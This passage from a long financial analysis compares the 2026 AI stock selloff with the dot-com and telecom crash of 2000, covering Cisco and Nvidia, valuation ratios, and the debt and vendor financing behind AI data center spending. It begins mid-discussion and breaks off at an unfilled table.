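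A shortage makes this worse. Customers who expect a long wait may order the same equipment from two suppliers and cancel whichever order is slower to arrive. Orders then exceed real demand, and suppliers buy parts and add capacity to meet them. When funding ends and customers cancel, suppliers have more parts and capacity than they need. In Perkins's account, as JRJ reports it, the equipment industry went from shortage to severe surplus in six months.

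This feedback may have set 2000 apart from earlier falls. The Nasdaq had already dropped between 13% and 26% at least four times in the years before its peak and recovered each time, according to Huxiu's August commentary *互联网泡沫前，纳指四次大跌都涨回来了* (2026). In 1996, for example, investors worried about falling memory-chip prices, excess inventories and rising interest rates, but the trouble stayed within part of the industry and the index went on to new highs. People who bought during each fall made money, which gave them a reason to buy again in the summer of 2000.

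The August commentary concludes that the size of a fall matters less than whether it damages funding, orders and profits. That is plausible, but the history can't show which matters more, because the one fall that was not followed by a recovery was also the largest of the five.

### Cisco's orders and its warehouse

Cisco made the routers and switches that carry internet traffic. On 27 March 2000 it became the world's most valuable company, worth $555.5 billion against Microsoft's $541.6 billion, according to Tiarsmith. Its shares had risen about 4,000% since the end of 1994.

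Cisco's sales kept growing long after its shares peaked. In the quarter ending in October 2000, the company sold $6.5 billion of equipment and services, 66% more than a year earlier. Sales rose again the next quarter, to $6.75 billion. An investor relying on these results could have concluded that the market was wrong about the company.

Cisco's sales then fell 30% in one quarter, to $4.7 billion in the three months to April 2001. Its customers had included the internet and telecom start-ups that could no longer raise money. Cisco had also committed to buying large quantities of parts during the shortage of 2000, when it was struggling to meet demand. It now had far more than it could use and took an inventory charge of about $2.25 billion, which is recorded when goods are worth less than the company paid for them. Cisco lost $2.7 billion that quarter.

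Cisco's shares peaked in March 2000, but its quarterly sales kept rising until around January 2001. Sales fell and the company made a loss in the quarter to April 2001, about a year after the shares peaked. By the time investors saw those results, the shares had already lost most of their value.

By October 2002 Cisco's shares had fallen nearly 90% from their peak, according to Perkins, or 87%, according to Tiarsmith. The company's business grew for decades afterwards, but its shares had been so expensive in 2000 that this growth took a quarter of a century to catch up with the price.

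### The telecom bust

Cisco's troubles were part of a wider collapse in telecommunications. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, a 2003 study by Couper, Hejkal and Wolman for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They argue that neither can be understood without the earlier changes in technology and regulation. These changes made the industry's future very hard to forecast, and the market's forecasts turned out to be badly wrong.

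The Telecommunications Act of 1996 had opened the way for new competitors by removing many of the rules that had limited the industry since the 1930s. Equipment makers boomed as the internet spread. Many companies then built networks in the same places. Richard Thayer, a telecom consultant near Washington, D.C., told Charles Gerena of the Richmond Fed that companies were laying fiber next to what others had put down a month before. They dug up so many streets that Washington's mayor temporarily banned new trenches.

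Each of these companies might have forecast total demand sensibly and still contributed to a glut, because they could not all win the same customers. They stopped building suddenly because the capital markets closed. Their mistaken forecasts had left them with little need to build afterwards, which helps explain why orders did not return once the first panic had passed.

The bust reached suppliers at different times. Gasman (2005), in a report for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, dates the sharp decline in telecom equipment shipments to 2000, but Cisco's sales were still growing at the end of that year. Cisco also sold to ordinary businesses, which may have delayed its fall.

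Network owners could last longer than start-ups such as Pets.com because they could still borrow for a time. Global Crossing, founded in 1997, built a fiber network that reached 27 countries and more than 200 cities. In 2001, over a year after the Nasdaq's peak, it raised another $1 billion and declared its network "fully funded". It filed for bankruptcy 221 days later (Sharp, *The Ghosts of Bubbles Past*, 2026). Shareholders got nothing, although much of the network is still in use.

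By its own account, Global Crossing had enough money to build its network, but that didn't guarantee the network would earn enough to repay the debt. A data center with a secure construction loan but uncertain customers faces the same risk.

Telecom companies worldwide accumulated more than $1 trillion in debt, and their shares lost $4 trillion in value, according to Noam (2006). Capital spending in the industry fell by half, and the equipment makers collapsed. The industry did not stabilize until 2004.

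Debt prolonged the crash because companies could keep going until they had to repay or refinance it, so they kept failing well after the boom had ended. Fraud also took time to come out. WorldCom, a large American telecom company, had broken accounting rules since 1999, and on a larger scale as business worsened, according to Huxiu. The full extent became public in 2002, the crash's third year. Meanwhile, the 2001 recession had spread the losses to companies that had nothing to do with the internet.

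### Perkins's comparison with 2026

Perkins compared this history with the AI selloff in his note of 18 November 2026, two days before the S&P 500's lowest close of the episode. Oracle was about 65% below its 2025 high, and his clients were asking whether AI shares had started to crash. He replied that it was too early to say.

According to JRJ, he gave several reasons for not yet calling it a crash. The hyperscalers had not cut their plans to build AI infrastructure. Demand for computing was still strong, judging by the price of renting graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. The Federal Reserve had only just begun to raise interest rates, whereas in 2000 it raised them by a quarter of a percentage point in both February and March and by half a point in May. Markets also tend to fall and rebound several times before a major crash.

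But Perkins observed that investors had similar grounds for optimism in the summer of 2000, and these did not prevent the crash. Buying after each fall had paid off for years. The internet was revolutionary, and the largest technology companies' profits were growing strongly. Investors were also moving their money out of loss-making start-ups and into profitable leaders such as Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft.

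The leading companies were vulnerable in 2000 because their customers depended on outside money, not because of their own finances. Perkins therefore advised investors to examine how buyers of chips and servers fund their purchases, and to look especially at suppliers whose customers borrow heavily. He also warned that a severe shortage can precede a glut, contrary to the common view that shortages are always good news. If customers are borrowing to buy scarce GPUs, tighter credit could make their orders disappear.

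Investors have compared Nvidia to Cisco for some time. Michael Burry, known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crisis, called Nvidia the Cisco of the AI boom in November 2025 (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent*). A year later, *Is Nvidia the Next Cisco?* (South, 2026) reported that Nvidia's shares had dropped 41% in a month despite an excellent quarter.

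Nvidia's revenue that quarter was up 103% from a year earlier, but growth like that doesn't show whether a boom will last. Cisco's revenue was still up 66% seven months after its shares peaked, and two quarters later its revenue fell sharply. This doesn't mean that Nvidia's sales will fall too, because a company whose boom is going to last would also report strong results.

GPU rental prices are better evidence because they reflect what customers will pay now and don't depend on a backlog of old orders. But high rents only show demand for the chips, not whether customers could afford them without new funding. Start-ups' demand for Cisco's equipment was also strong while investors were paying for it.

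JRJ reports Perkins as saying that the S&P 500 still set a record in the first six months after the Nasdaq began to fall, and that the broader decline came only when the economy weakened. The claim about the record is true, but it could give the impression that the index kept setting records all summer. The S&P 500's record close came on 24 March 2000, only two weeks after the Nasdaq's peak, and it did not set another until 2007.

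On 1 September 2000 the S&P 500 closed at 1,520.77, less than half a percent below its March record. Perkins's broader point holds because the S&P 500 stayed near its high for almost six months while the Nasdaq remained well below its own.

In 2026 the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq peaked on the same day, so neither peak gave early warning of a fall in the other index. The chip index had peaked more than three months earlier. If chip shares led the market down in 2026 as the Nasdaq did in 2000, the broad market's records in early October did not mean it was safe. But chip shares often fall sharply without a wider crash, so the parallel is only suggestive.

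Much depends on whether customers can keep spending. Months before the selloff, Perkins (2026) argued in *The AI capex debate* that the AI boom was largely funded by money circulating among the same companies. Hyperscalers were going to spend about $700 billion on data centers that year, and part of that money came back to them as orders from AI developers they had invested in, or as gains on those investments. He thought the spending could last only if a much larger share of revenue came from businesses and consumers outside this group.

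Later evidence was more encouraging. At the end of November, Warren and Gildea (2026) estimated in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* that AI infrastructure revenue covered 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers already in service. They found that companies had built ahead of paying customers before past busts, but that AI companies had not done so thus far.

But revenue would have to grow 64% a year to cover the data centers that companies had committed to build over the next two years, and customers could still cut undelivered chip orders. If some of the revenue behind the 143% is investors' money that AI developers pass on to data center owners, that part would shrink when funding tightened, as the start-ups' orders to Cisco did.

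## Were AI stocks as overpriced as dot-com stocks?

Relative to their companies' profits, AI stocks were much cheaper in October 2026 than dot-com stocks were in March 2000. But by one widely used measure, which compares prices with the previous ten years of profits, the S&P 500 was nearly as expensive before the AI selloff as it had been in 2000. The measures differ because profits had risen so fast, so whether AI stocks were as overpriced as dot-com stocks depends on whether those profits last.

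### Two ways a share price can fall

A share's price-earnings ratio is its price divided by the company's yearly earnings per share. A company that earns $2 a share and trades at $80 has a ratio of 40. The share price can fall because earnings fall, because investors pay less for each dollar of earnings, or both.

If a share's price-to-earnings ratio falls from 80 to 30 and earnings don't change, its price falls by 62.5%. A fall in the ratio from 30 to 20 lowers the price by 33%, or by 53% if earnings also drop by 30%. A very expensive share can therefore crash while the company does well, but a share that starts at a ratio of 30 is unlikely to lose as much unless earnings fall too.

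Analysts calculate the price-to-earnings ratio from either the past year's earnings or the earnings they forecast for the next twelve months. The two ratios can differ greatly for fast-growing companies. On 20 November 2026, Nvidia traded at 15 times its past earnings but only 8.2 times its forecast earnings (Phillips, 2026, *Nvidia Stock Has Crashed 48% and Now Trades at 15 Times Earnings*). Comparing a ratio based on past earnings for 2000 with one based on forecast earnings for 2026 therefore makes stocks in 2026 look cheaper than they were.

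The ratio of stock prices to forecast earnings can also fall when prices don't. John Butters, an analyst at the financial data company FactSet, put this ratio at 23.1 for the S&P 500 on 29 October 2025, when the index was at about 6,900. On 20 November 2026, the index closed at 6,910 and the ratio was 16.4, according to *US MARKETS CALL*, a research firm's newsletter (Yardeni, 2026). The ratio fell because forecast earnings were about 40% higher.

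### Ratios at the two peaks

Estimates of the Nasdaq's price-earnings ratio in March 2000 are usually above 80. They vary widely because many companies on the exchange were losing money, and leaving those companies out lowers the ratio. Newman put the ratio at 28 on 20 November 2026, without specifying past or forecast earnings. If the two figures are comparable, a fall in the ratio from 80 to 28 would by itself have cut the Nasdaq's value in 2000 by about 65%.

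Valuation data are better for the S&P 500. Its ratio of price to forecast earnings was 23.4 on 1 September 2000, which FactSet calls the highest in the 20 years to May 2020. On 5 November 2026 it was 17.7, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7, Below Its 10-Year Average* (2026). The index was then about 6% below its 6 October record, so the ratio had probably been about 19 at the record. On this measure, the S&P 500 was about a fifth cheaper at its 2026 record than in September 2000.

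The gap was larger for technology shares. In *Reality check for artificial intelligence*, the asset manager Vontobel put the American technology sector's valuation in early August 2026 at 49% of its dot-com peak. In November, two strategists at the bank Truist calculated that the sector's price-to-earnings ratio had fallen by about 42% in twelve months. Only the dot-com bust and the 2008 financial crisis had led to similar falls in almost 30 years, according to *堪比互联网泡沫破灭和金融危机！美国科技股市盈率暴跌42%，转折点是否临近* (樊, 2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

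The Truist strategists noted that technology's price-to-earnings ratio had more than doubled by the peak of the dot-com boom in 2000, but in November 2026 it was lower than at the end of 2022, when the rise in share prices began. Rising profits therefore account for all the gains that technology shares still had in November 2026, whereas much of the gain in 2000 came from investors paying more for each dollar of profit.

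The cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE), which the economist Robert Shiller developed, gives a different result from the other measures. It divides the S&P 500's price by its average earnings over the previous ten years, after adjusting for inflation. Averaging over a decade keeps one unusually good or bad year from distorting the result.

CAPE reached its record of about 44 around the start of 2000. It was close to that record in August 2026, according to *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026), a post by economists at the European Central Bank (ECB). *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026), an article from the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion, puts CAPE at nearly 39 on 7 November, which implies about 41 at the market's October record. On 20 November, the economist Menzie Chinn wrote in Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026) that he still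 considered CAPE very high, even though price ratios based on forecast earnings had dropped sharply.

| Measure | Earnings used | 2000 | At the October 2026 record | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | Forecast for next 12 months | 23.4 (1 September) | about 19 (estimate) | 16.4 (20 November) |
| S&P 500, CAPE | Average of past 10 years | about 44 (record) | about 41 (estimate) | nearly 39 (7 November) |
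| Nasdaq | Not specified | above 80 (March) | – | 28 (20 November) |
| Chipmakers in the S&P 500 | Forecast for next 12 months | – | – | 9.4 (20 November) |

CAPE and the forecast ratio use the same price, so the difference comes entirely from earnings. Dividing 39 by 17.7 gives 2.2, so analysts expected the coming year's profits to be more than twice the average of the past decade. The same calculation with the two highs from 2000 gives about 1.9. The S&P 500 looked cheap in 2026 only to people who believed that profits would stay far above their past level, by an even wider margin than in 2000.

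The S&P 500 offered slightly more than government bonds in 2026 but less in 2000, which makes 2026 look better. By The Culled Criterion's figures, at 17.7 times forecast earnings, $100 invested in the S&P 500 bought $5.65 of forecast yearly earnings, while ten-year US government bonds paid 4.86%. In September 2000, $100 bought $4.27 of forecast earnings, and government bonds paid a little under 6%. The extra return in 2026 was small, though, for investors who were also taking on the risk that the forecasts were wrong.

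### Could the profits last?

Optimists based their case on profits. Yardeni wrote on 7 November that earnings had driven the market up and that "valuations are falling while earnings are soaring." Analysts' earnings forecasts had risen 34% since the start of the year, while share prices had risen only 7%.

Other figures on profits were also strong:

- S&P 500 companies had their second-highest net profit margin in more than 15 years in the third quarter, according to FactSet. A net profit margin is the share of revenue left after all costs.
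- Around the start of November analysts were raising their forecasts for the current quarter, as they had in each of the previous two.
- Citi's *Why the Macro Data Says AI Is Not a Bubble* (2026), published in August, noted that profit margins had shrunk during earlier investment bubbles but were now close to record highs.
- Production of high-tech goods was growing 11% a year, compared with about 50% in the dot-com boom, according to the same note.

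These figures are a real difference from 2000, when many of the most popular companies had no profits. But rising forecasts are weak evidence that a selloff will stop. In 2000, technology companies' profit forecasts held up for six months after the Nasdaq's peak, and even in late December forecasters expected corporate profits to grow in 2001. Instead, S&P 500 companies' operating earnings, which exclude many one-off costs, fell by about 30%.

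By 20 November 2026, only six weeks had passed since the Nasdaq's record. Six weeks after the 2000 peak, in late April, forecasts still looked healthy. Measuring from the chip index's high in June 2026 is slightly more reassuring, because forecasts had held up for five months since then, but in 2000 they took six months to fall.

One early sign of weakness was that S&P 500 companies were beating analysts' forecasts by the smallest margin since the end of 2022, according to FactSet. They were still beating them, though, so this meant only that forecasts had moved closer to results.

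Since 1985, analysts' longer-term forecasts of earnings growth for S&P 500 companies have averaged about 13% a year, while actual growth has averaged about 7%. Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, calculated these figures, which appear in *Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In June 2026, analysts were predicting growth of around 20% a year, according to Lamont's *A pessimistic take on optimistic growth forecasts*.

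If earnings grow 20% a year, they reach about 2.5 times their starting level after five years. At 7% a year they reach only 1.4 times that level, which is 44% less than investors expected. Drawing on research by Pedro Bordalo and three other economists, Lamont argued that when earnings are growing well, investors assume the growth will continue and pay too much for shares. He expected the next five years to disappoint shareholders, as the years after the dot-com boom had.

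Forecasts for a single year can be much more accurate. At the end of 2023, analysts expected S&P 500 companies to earn $244.46 a share in 2024, and they earned about $243 (Butters, 2025, *Are Industry Analysts Overestimating S&P 500 EPS For 2026?*). Lamont's figures therefore cast more doubt on prices that depend on many years of growth than on the ratio of price to next year's expected earnings. But there was no bust in 2024, and forecasters make their worst errors when conditions change suddenly.

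A spending boom can also make profits look better than they are. When a company buys AI chips, the seller records the revenue immediately, but the buyer spreads the cost over the years in which it expects to use them. Suppose a cloud company pays $100 for chips that cost $30 to make and that it expects to use for five years. In the first year the chipmaker earns $70 and the cloud company records a cost of $20, so their combined profit rises by $50. If the cloud company buys nothing the next year, the chipmaker earns nothing from it, but the cloud company still records its $20 cost. Their combined profit from these chips goes from a gain of $50 to a loss of $20. (Revenue from renting out the chips would improve both years.)

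Neither company in this example has done anything wrong, and the first year's profit is real, but it can't be repeated without another purchase. A low price-earnings ratio can therefore mean that a share is cheap or that its earnings are temporarily high. In industries such as memory chips, ratios are often low at the top of a boom.

Much of the increase in earnings forecasts came from the AI build-out. In May 2026, Lance Roberts, chief investment strategist at RIA Advisors, compared analysts' forecasts of 2027 earnings with those from January and found no increase outside AI infrastructure and energy companies, according to *S&P 500 Other Than AI Infrastructure Is Growing at 0%* (Phillips, 2026).

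In the third quarter, however, the "Magnificent 7" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) reported slower earnings growth than the other 493 companies in the S&P 500, according to FactSet. This suggests that profit growth had spread beyond the seven, but not necessarily beyond AI, because the 493 include chipmakers such as Micron and AMD.

In an October article for Foreign Affairs, which Huxiu summarized, Rockefeller International chairman Ruchir Sharma argued that government deficits supported more than half of American corporate profits. He used an accounting rule called the Kalecki–Levy equation. When a government spends more than it collects in taxes, the extra money becomes income for others, and some of it ends up as company profit. The rule can't show how much profit would disappear if the deficit shrank, because households and companies would also change what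 they spend and save. Like Perkins, Sharma worried that money was circulating between technology companies and the AI developers they invested in.

### Nvidia and Cisco as businesses

Nvidia in 2026 was growing faster than Cisco in 2000, with higher profit margins and a far lower valuation. Its data center revenue rose 110% to $107.6 billion in the latest quarter, according to South.

| | Cisco in 2000 | Nvidia in 2026 |
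|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth over a year, quarter to October | 66% | 103% |
| Gross margin | about 64% | 71% to 72% (company forecast for the next quarter) |
| Price to yearly earnings at the high | about 200 | 34 |
| Fall from the high in Mackintosh's comparison | 52% | 48% |
| Price to yearly earnings after that fall | about 100 | 15 |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the products. Cisco's ratios divide its market value by its profit of about $2.7 billion for the financial year that ended in July 2000. Cisco also published a higher profit figure that left out some costs, which would lower the ratio at the stock's high to about 140. Nvidia's ratios use adjusted earnings for the last four reported quarters.

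Mackintosh found similar falls in Cisco's and Nvidia's shares, but their valuations afterwards were very different. After losing about half its value, Cisco still traded at about 100 times its yearly profit. With no change in profit, a drop in that ratio of price to profit from 200 to Nvidia's October level of 34 would have cut Cisco's share price by 83%, most of the roughly 90% it actually lost by 2002.

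Nvidia's price-to-earnings ratio dropped from 34 to 15 in six weeks. It fell by a larger percentage than the share price because a record quarter raised the company's yearly earnings. Phillips puts the median ratio since 2014 at 45. With the ratio already at 15, Nvidia's shares would almost certainly not fall another 80% from their November price unless profits collapsed.

Such a collapse is possible, as Cisco's lost orders showed in 2001. High margins help a company in good times but make its profits vulnerable to falling prices. Suppose a chipmaker earns $60 on $100 of sales. If it has to cut its prices by 30% and sells the same number of chips, its revenue drops to $70, its costs stay at $40, and its profit halves to $30. Nvidia also got 36% of its revenue in the latest quarter from three direct customers, so its revenue could suffer if one of them bought less.

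Yardeni described the threat from US controls on chip exports, which the government was tightening after allegations that American companies' chips were reaching China indirectly. Investors feared that the tighter controls would reduce demand and push down chip prices. Chipmakers' valuations had already dropped, and Yardeni warned that if investors were right, the companies' earnings would soon grow more slowly or fall.

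Regulators were also examining Nvidia's accounting, which raised doubts about the earnings it had already reported. If those earnings were overstated, its true price-to-earnings ratio was higher than 15.

Some calculations made the price look more attractive than the ratio alone justified. Phillips calculated that a buyer at the 20 November price would earn 10% a year until 2031 if Nvidia's profit grew by only 7.9% in total over five years and the ratio rose to 20. If the ratio stayed at 15, earnings per share would have to grow by about 61% for the same return, leaving dividends aside.

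### What makes a boom a bubble?

People who disagreed about whether AI was a bubble often defined the word differently. In January, The Irish Times (2026) defined a bubble strictly, as prices that exceed any rational estimate of future returns, which implies some kind of mania. It concluded that AI was a boom that might turn into a bust, rather than a bubble, because it was hard to show that investors were irrational.

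That definition is clear but hard to apply, because nobody can observe a rational estimate of AI's future profits. Other definitions rely on what investors can measure. In an August interview with Fortune (2026), the strategist Dhaval Joshi defined a bubble by its speed, saying that people can make a fortune in weeks or months and lose it just as quickly. CoreWeave, whose shares quadrupled and then lost the whole gain, comes close to this description, but the S&P 500 does not.

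Sharma looked for four excesses: high valuations, too many people holding the shares, too much investment and too much debt. He found all four in October 2026. Lamont's signs of a bubble include companies selling large amounts of new stock, since their owners may want to sell while prices are high. In *Waiting for the IPO wave*, he took the shortage of new listings as evidence that AI wasn't yet a bubble. Anthropic's record listing in November weakened that argument, although it was only one listing.

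The ECB economists argued that prices were likely to fall whether or not AI was a bubble. They made the argument in a blog post on 17 August, which gave their own views, not the bank's official position. The post applied existing research to AI, mainly a 2009 paper by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi about share prices during technological revolutions. It included a chart of hypothetical price paths but gave no probability, size or date for a fall.

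In their rational explanation, a high price for shares in an uncertain new technology can be reasonable even if failure is likely, because early investors can lose only what they put in, while their possible gains are very large. Andersson and colleagues explained Nvidia's 20-fold rise since 2022 in this way. At first, investors can spread the risk by holding shares in other industries. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, its failure would hurt those industries too, so investors demand a higher return for holding any shares.

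A small increase in that required return can cause a large fall in the share price. Suppose a company pays out all its earnings, which grow 5% a year forever. If investors require a return of 8%, the share is worth 1 ÷ (0.08 − 0.05), or about 33 times next year's earnings. If they require 9%, it is worth 25 times those earnings. The price falls by a quarter even though the technology works and profits are as expected.

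In the behavioral explanation, overconfident investors push prices above what the companies are worth, and prices fall when that confidence fades. The economists thought this could cause an even sharper fall than the rational process. They also noted that strong enough profit growth could prevent the fall in the rational case, and that prices might rise much further before any correction.

News reports made the post's finding sound firmer. Randall (2026), in *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?*, wrote that a correction could be severe whether valuations were rational or speculative, but the post used "severe" to describe the consequences a sharp correction would have in the euro area. It estimated that households there had about €440 billion invested in US technology shares, mostly through funds, often without knowing how concentrated their holdings were. This is the amount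 at risk, not an estimate of losses.

The post's prediction gave no date or size, so the November selloff can't confirm it, and another year of rising prices would not have refuted it. The post's explanation of how prices can fall rationally does fit one feature of the selloff, because price-to-earnings ratios dropped while analysts were still raising their forecasts. But the same pattern would have appeared if investors didn't believe those forecasts. For example, if investors thought chipmakers should trade at 15 times earnings but paid only 9.4 times forecast earnings, they expected profits about 37% below analysts' forecasts.

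The size of a fall is therefore poor evidence of a bubble in the strict sense. Mackintosh's seven shares could have lost half their value because investors had been irrational, because the risks had grown, or because reasonable hopes had turned out wrong.

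## Who pays for the AI build-out, and could the money dry up?

Until 2026, hyperscalers such as Microsoft and Amazon paid for most of the AI build-out from their own cash. Then their spending outgrew the cash coming in, and they began to borrow much more. Smaller companies depend on lenders and investors even more heavily. Funding was still available in early December 2026, but it had become expensive for some of the weakest borrowers.

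### From chatbot users to chipmakers

Consumers and businesses pay AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic for their services. The developers rent computing power from hyperscalers or from neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that specialize in AI computing. Hyperscalers and neoclouds buy chips from Nvidia and its rivals, and build or lease data centers.

| Who pays | For what | Where the money comes from | Reliance on borrowing |
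|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers and businesses | AI services | Income and revenue, but venture capital for many start-ups | Low |
| AI developers | Computing power | Customers and investors | They need regular new funding |
| Hyperscalers | Chips, data centers, leases | Profits from established businesses, and bonds | Rising fast |
| Neoclouds | Chips, data centers | Customers' contracts, loans, bonds, chipmakers' investments | High |
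| Data center owners | Construction | Loans backed by tenants' leases | High |

Even the first payment in this chain often depends on investors. According to a summary by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Dario Perkins of TS Lombard wrote in a 22 October report that about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue came from 1% of their customers. Most of those customers were loss-making AI start-ups funded by venture capital.

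The 80% figure alone is weak evidence, because 1% of a large customer base can still be thousands of companies. How those companies are funded matters more. If venture capital funds invest less, start-ups will buy fewer AI services and developers will have less to spend on computing, much as Cisco's customers cut their orders when their funding ended.

The AI industry's revenue is also far below what it needs. Perkins cited studies which found that the industry would need $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion a year by 2030 to earn a reasonable return on its spending. That was about 14 times its revenue in October, so revenue would have to nearly double every year for four years. *"How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?"* (Ma, 2026) reports a calculation by the research firm Gartner that data center owners need $8.5 trillion in total revenue through 2030 to cover their capital spending,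 their financing costs and a 12% return. Both figures are estimates of the revenue needed, not forecasts.

### How profitable companies ran short of cash

Free cash flow is the cash a business generates from its operations, less its capital spending. Suppose a cloud company generates $150 billion and spends $180 billion on chips and data centers. Its free cash flow is minus $30 billion, and it has to borrow, sell shares or use savings to cover the gap. But if it expects the equipment to last six years, only $30 billion of the $180 billion counts against this year's profit. The company can therefore report a large profit while spending more cash than it generates.

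Free cash flow had turned negative in 2026 for most US hyperscalers, though earnings had so far broadly kept pace with expectations, according to Croucher's account of *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga and colleagues, 2026). Six ECB staff wrote the analysis, which appeared in the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) on 18 November.

The analysis also cites forecasts that capital spending by the biggest American technology companies could total about $5.5 trillion by 2030. If that total starts with 2026, it averages $1.1 trillion a year, slightly more than the roughly $1 trillion a year that Perkins estimated American technology companies were already spending on AI in October.

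Some of the reported earnings brought in no cash. Alphabet and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic and record a gain when those stakes rise in value (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). A company can't spend such a gain on construction unless it sells some of its stake or borrows against it.

Borrowing grew quickly as a result. By October 2026, the Federal Reserve had counted more than $680 billion of debt issued that year for advanced computing, about five times the total for 2023. That debt made up about 31% of what nonfinancial companies borrowed through investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider relatively safe), up from less than 6% in 2023. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports these figures.

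*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), published in January by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, had predicted that companies would have to rely less on operating cash and more on debt, including loans from private funds. It judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate, but noted that share prices had run far ahead of what debt markets implied about the boom.

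Financial firms became more worried about AI during the year. The Federal Reserve surveyed 23 market contacts in September and October, before the worst of the AI selloff, and 87% named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May.

### Meta's Hyperion and the debt outside the accounts

Hyperion, Meta's data center project in Louisiana, shows how a company can take on a large obligation without reporting much debt. Perkins put its cost at $30 billion. Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, and their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion. Meta backed the debt by promising to rent the data center for 20 years. The bonds had an A+ credit rating and yielded 6.58%, or about $1.8 billion a year.

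The joint venture owes the $27 billion, so Meta's balance sheet doesn't show it. Meta does owe rent, but its 20-year lease consists of five four-year leases. Perkins wrote that Meta's accounts therefore show only a very small part of the obligation. US accounting rules also keep a lease off the balance sheet until the tenant can use the building, so hyperscalers don't report leases on unfinished data centers as debt.

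If Meta no longer wanted Hyperion, who bore the loss would depend on how binding Meta's promise is. The bondholders bear much of the risk if Meta can leave after four years and owe nothing more, but if it has to cover their losses, the debt is effectively Meta's. The A+ rating suggests that lenders were counting on Meta, because an empty data center would be poor security for a loan covering 90% of its cost.

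Estimates of such commitments across the industry vary widely:

| Estimate by | Companies | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | More than $3 trillion | Leases that haven't started, purchase contracts, guarantees |
| ECB | The same seven and Anthropic | More than $4 trillion | Off-balance-sheet commitments |
| TS Lombard | The whole AI industry | $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion | Hidden liabilities |

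About $1 trillion of the Federal Reserve's total is leases. Most of the rest is guarantees of equipment's future value and take-or-pay contracts, in which a customer promises to pay for a certain amount of a product whether or not it uses it. By comparison, the seven companies' reported debt was likely to exceed $800 billion by the end of the year, according to Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor.

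The Federal Reserve pointed out that the $3 trillion is not directly comparable with the $800 billion. The $3 trillion adds up payments due over many years without discounting later ones to their value today. A promise to pay $10 billion a year for ten years counts as $100 billion, but at an interest rate of 6% it is worth only about $74 billion today. The total also includes guarantees that may never cost anything. These differences may explain why TS Lombard's estimate is lower even though it covers more companies.

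The commitments are still large enough to change the companies' reported finances. The ECB paper warned that if earnings disappoint, the full debt for the build-out would gradually appear on balance sheets and credit ratings would worsen. Lichtenberg compared this with Citigroup, which in December 2007 moved $49 billion of assets from off-balance-sheet investment vehicles back onto its own balance sheet. Citigroup acted under pressure to avoid fire sales and downgrades, while most AI leases will be added to the companies' accounts on a known schedule as data centers open.

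Costs will follow the same schedule. A company doesn't begin to depreciate a data center until it is in use, and AI developers don't record rent on a building that hasn't opened. Perkins compared this with the low introductory "teaser" rates on American mortgages before the 2008 crisis. He thought AI companies' finances could change fundamentally within 12 months once enough data centers opened. The companies will also begin to earn revenue from those data centers, so the change will hurt only if customers are slow to arrive.

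### Nvidia's support for its customers

In vendor financing, a supplier helps customers buy its products by lending to them, investing in them or guaranteeing their debts. Telecom equipment makers did this during the dot-com boom. Nvidia owns stakes in its customer CoreWeave and in OpenAI and Anthropic.

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer spends the money on computing power from a cloud company, which uses the $10 billion to buy chips from the same chipmaker. The chipmaker has its cash back and reports $10 billion of revenue, but in effect it has traded $10 billion worth of chips for a stake in the developer. This may be an excellent trade if the developer succeeds, but if the developer fails, the chipmaker will have given the chips away.

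Outsiders can't easily tell how much customers would have bought without this help. According to the ECB analysis, such deals inflate the expected revenues of both the chipmaker and the cloud company. Perkins cited BIS research that found more than 55% of the investment in AI companies came from other AI companies. That figure covers investment, not sales, so it doesn't mean that more than half of Nvidia's revenue is its own money coming back.

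Chipmakers also guarantee the future value of chips that customers use as security for loans, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai's summary of the Federal Reserve's report. Suppose a neocloud borrows to buy $100 million of chips, and the chipmaker guarantees that they will be worth $40 million in three years. If they are worth only $15 million by then, the chipmaker owes $25 million. Chip values are most likely to fall that far in a slump, when the chipmaker's own sales would be falling too. The Federal Reserve concluded that these companies may be much more exposed to a downturn than the debts on their balance sheets suggest.

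Croucher reported that by late November Nvidia was promising to be "disciplined and selective" about such support. That should reduce Nvidia's risk, but it also takes away one source of money for its weaker customers.

### Strong and weak borrowers

Hyperscalers could still borrow easily in the autumn of 2026. On 6 November, ECB President Christine Lagarde (2026) wrote to two members of the European Parliament that heavy bond sales had raised hyperscalers' borrowing costs in dollars and euros. But she said euro-area investors had absorbed the new bonds smoothly, with only small, temporary effects on similar companies' bonds. She expected AI borrowing to grow substantially and to involve many more companies.

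The ECB analysis also found that spreads on hyperscalers' bonds, the extra interest they pay compared with safer borrowers, had widened. Across the American market, however, spreads on investment-grade bonds had changed little by late October, and those on riskier bonds had risen only slightly. Both were still below their long-run medians. Lenders were therefore charging more for AI debt without retreating from corporate debt in general.

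Weaker borrowers faced very different terms:

| Borrower | How it expects to repay | Borrowing cost or other sign of strain |
|---|---|---|
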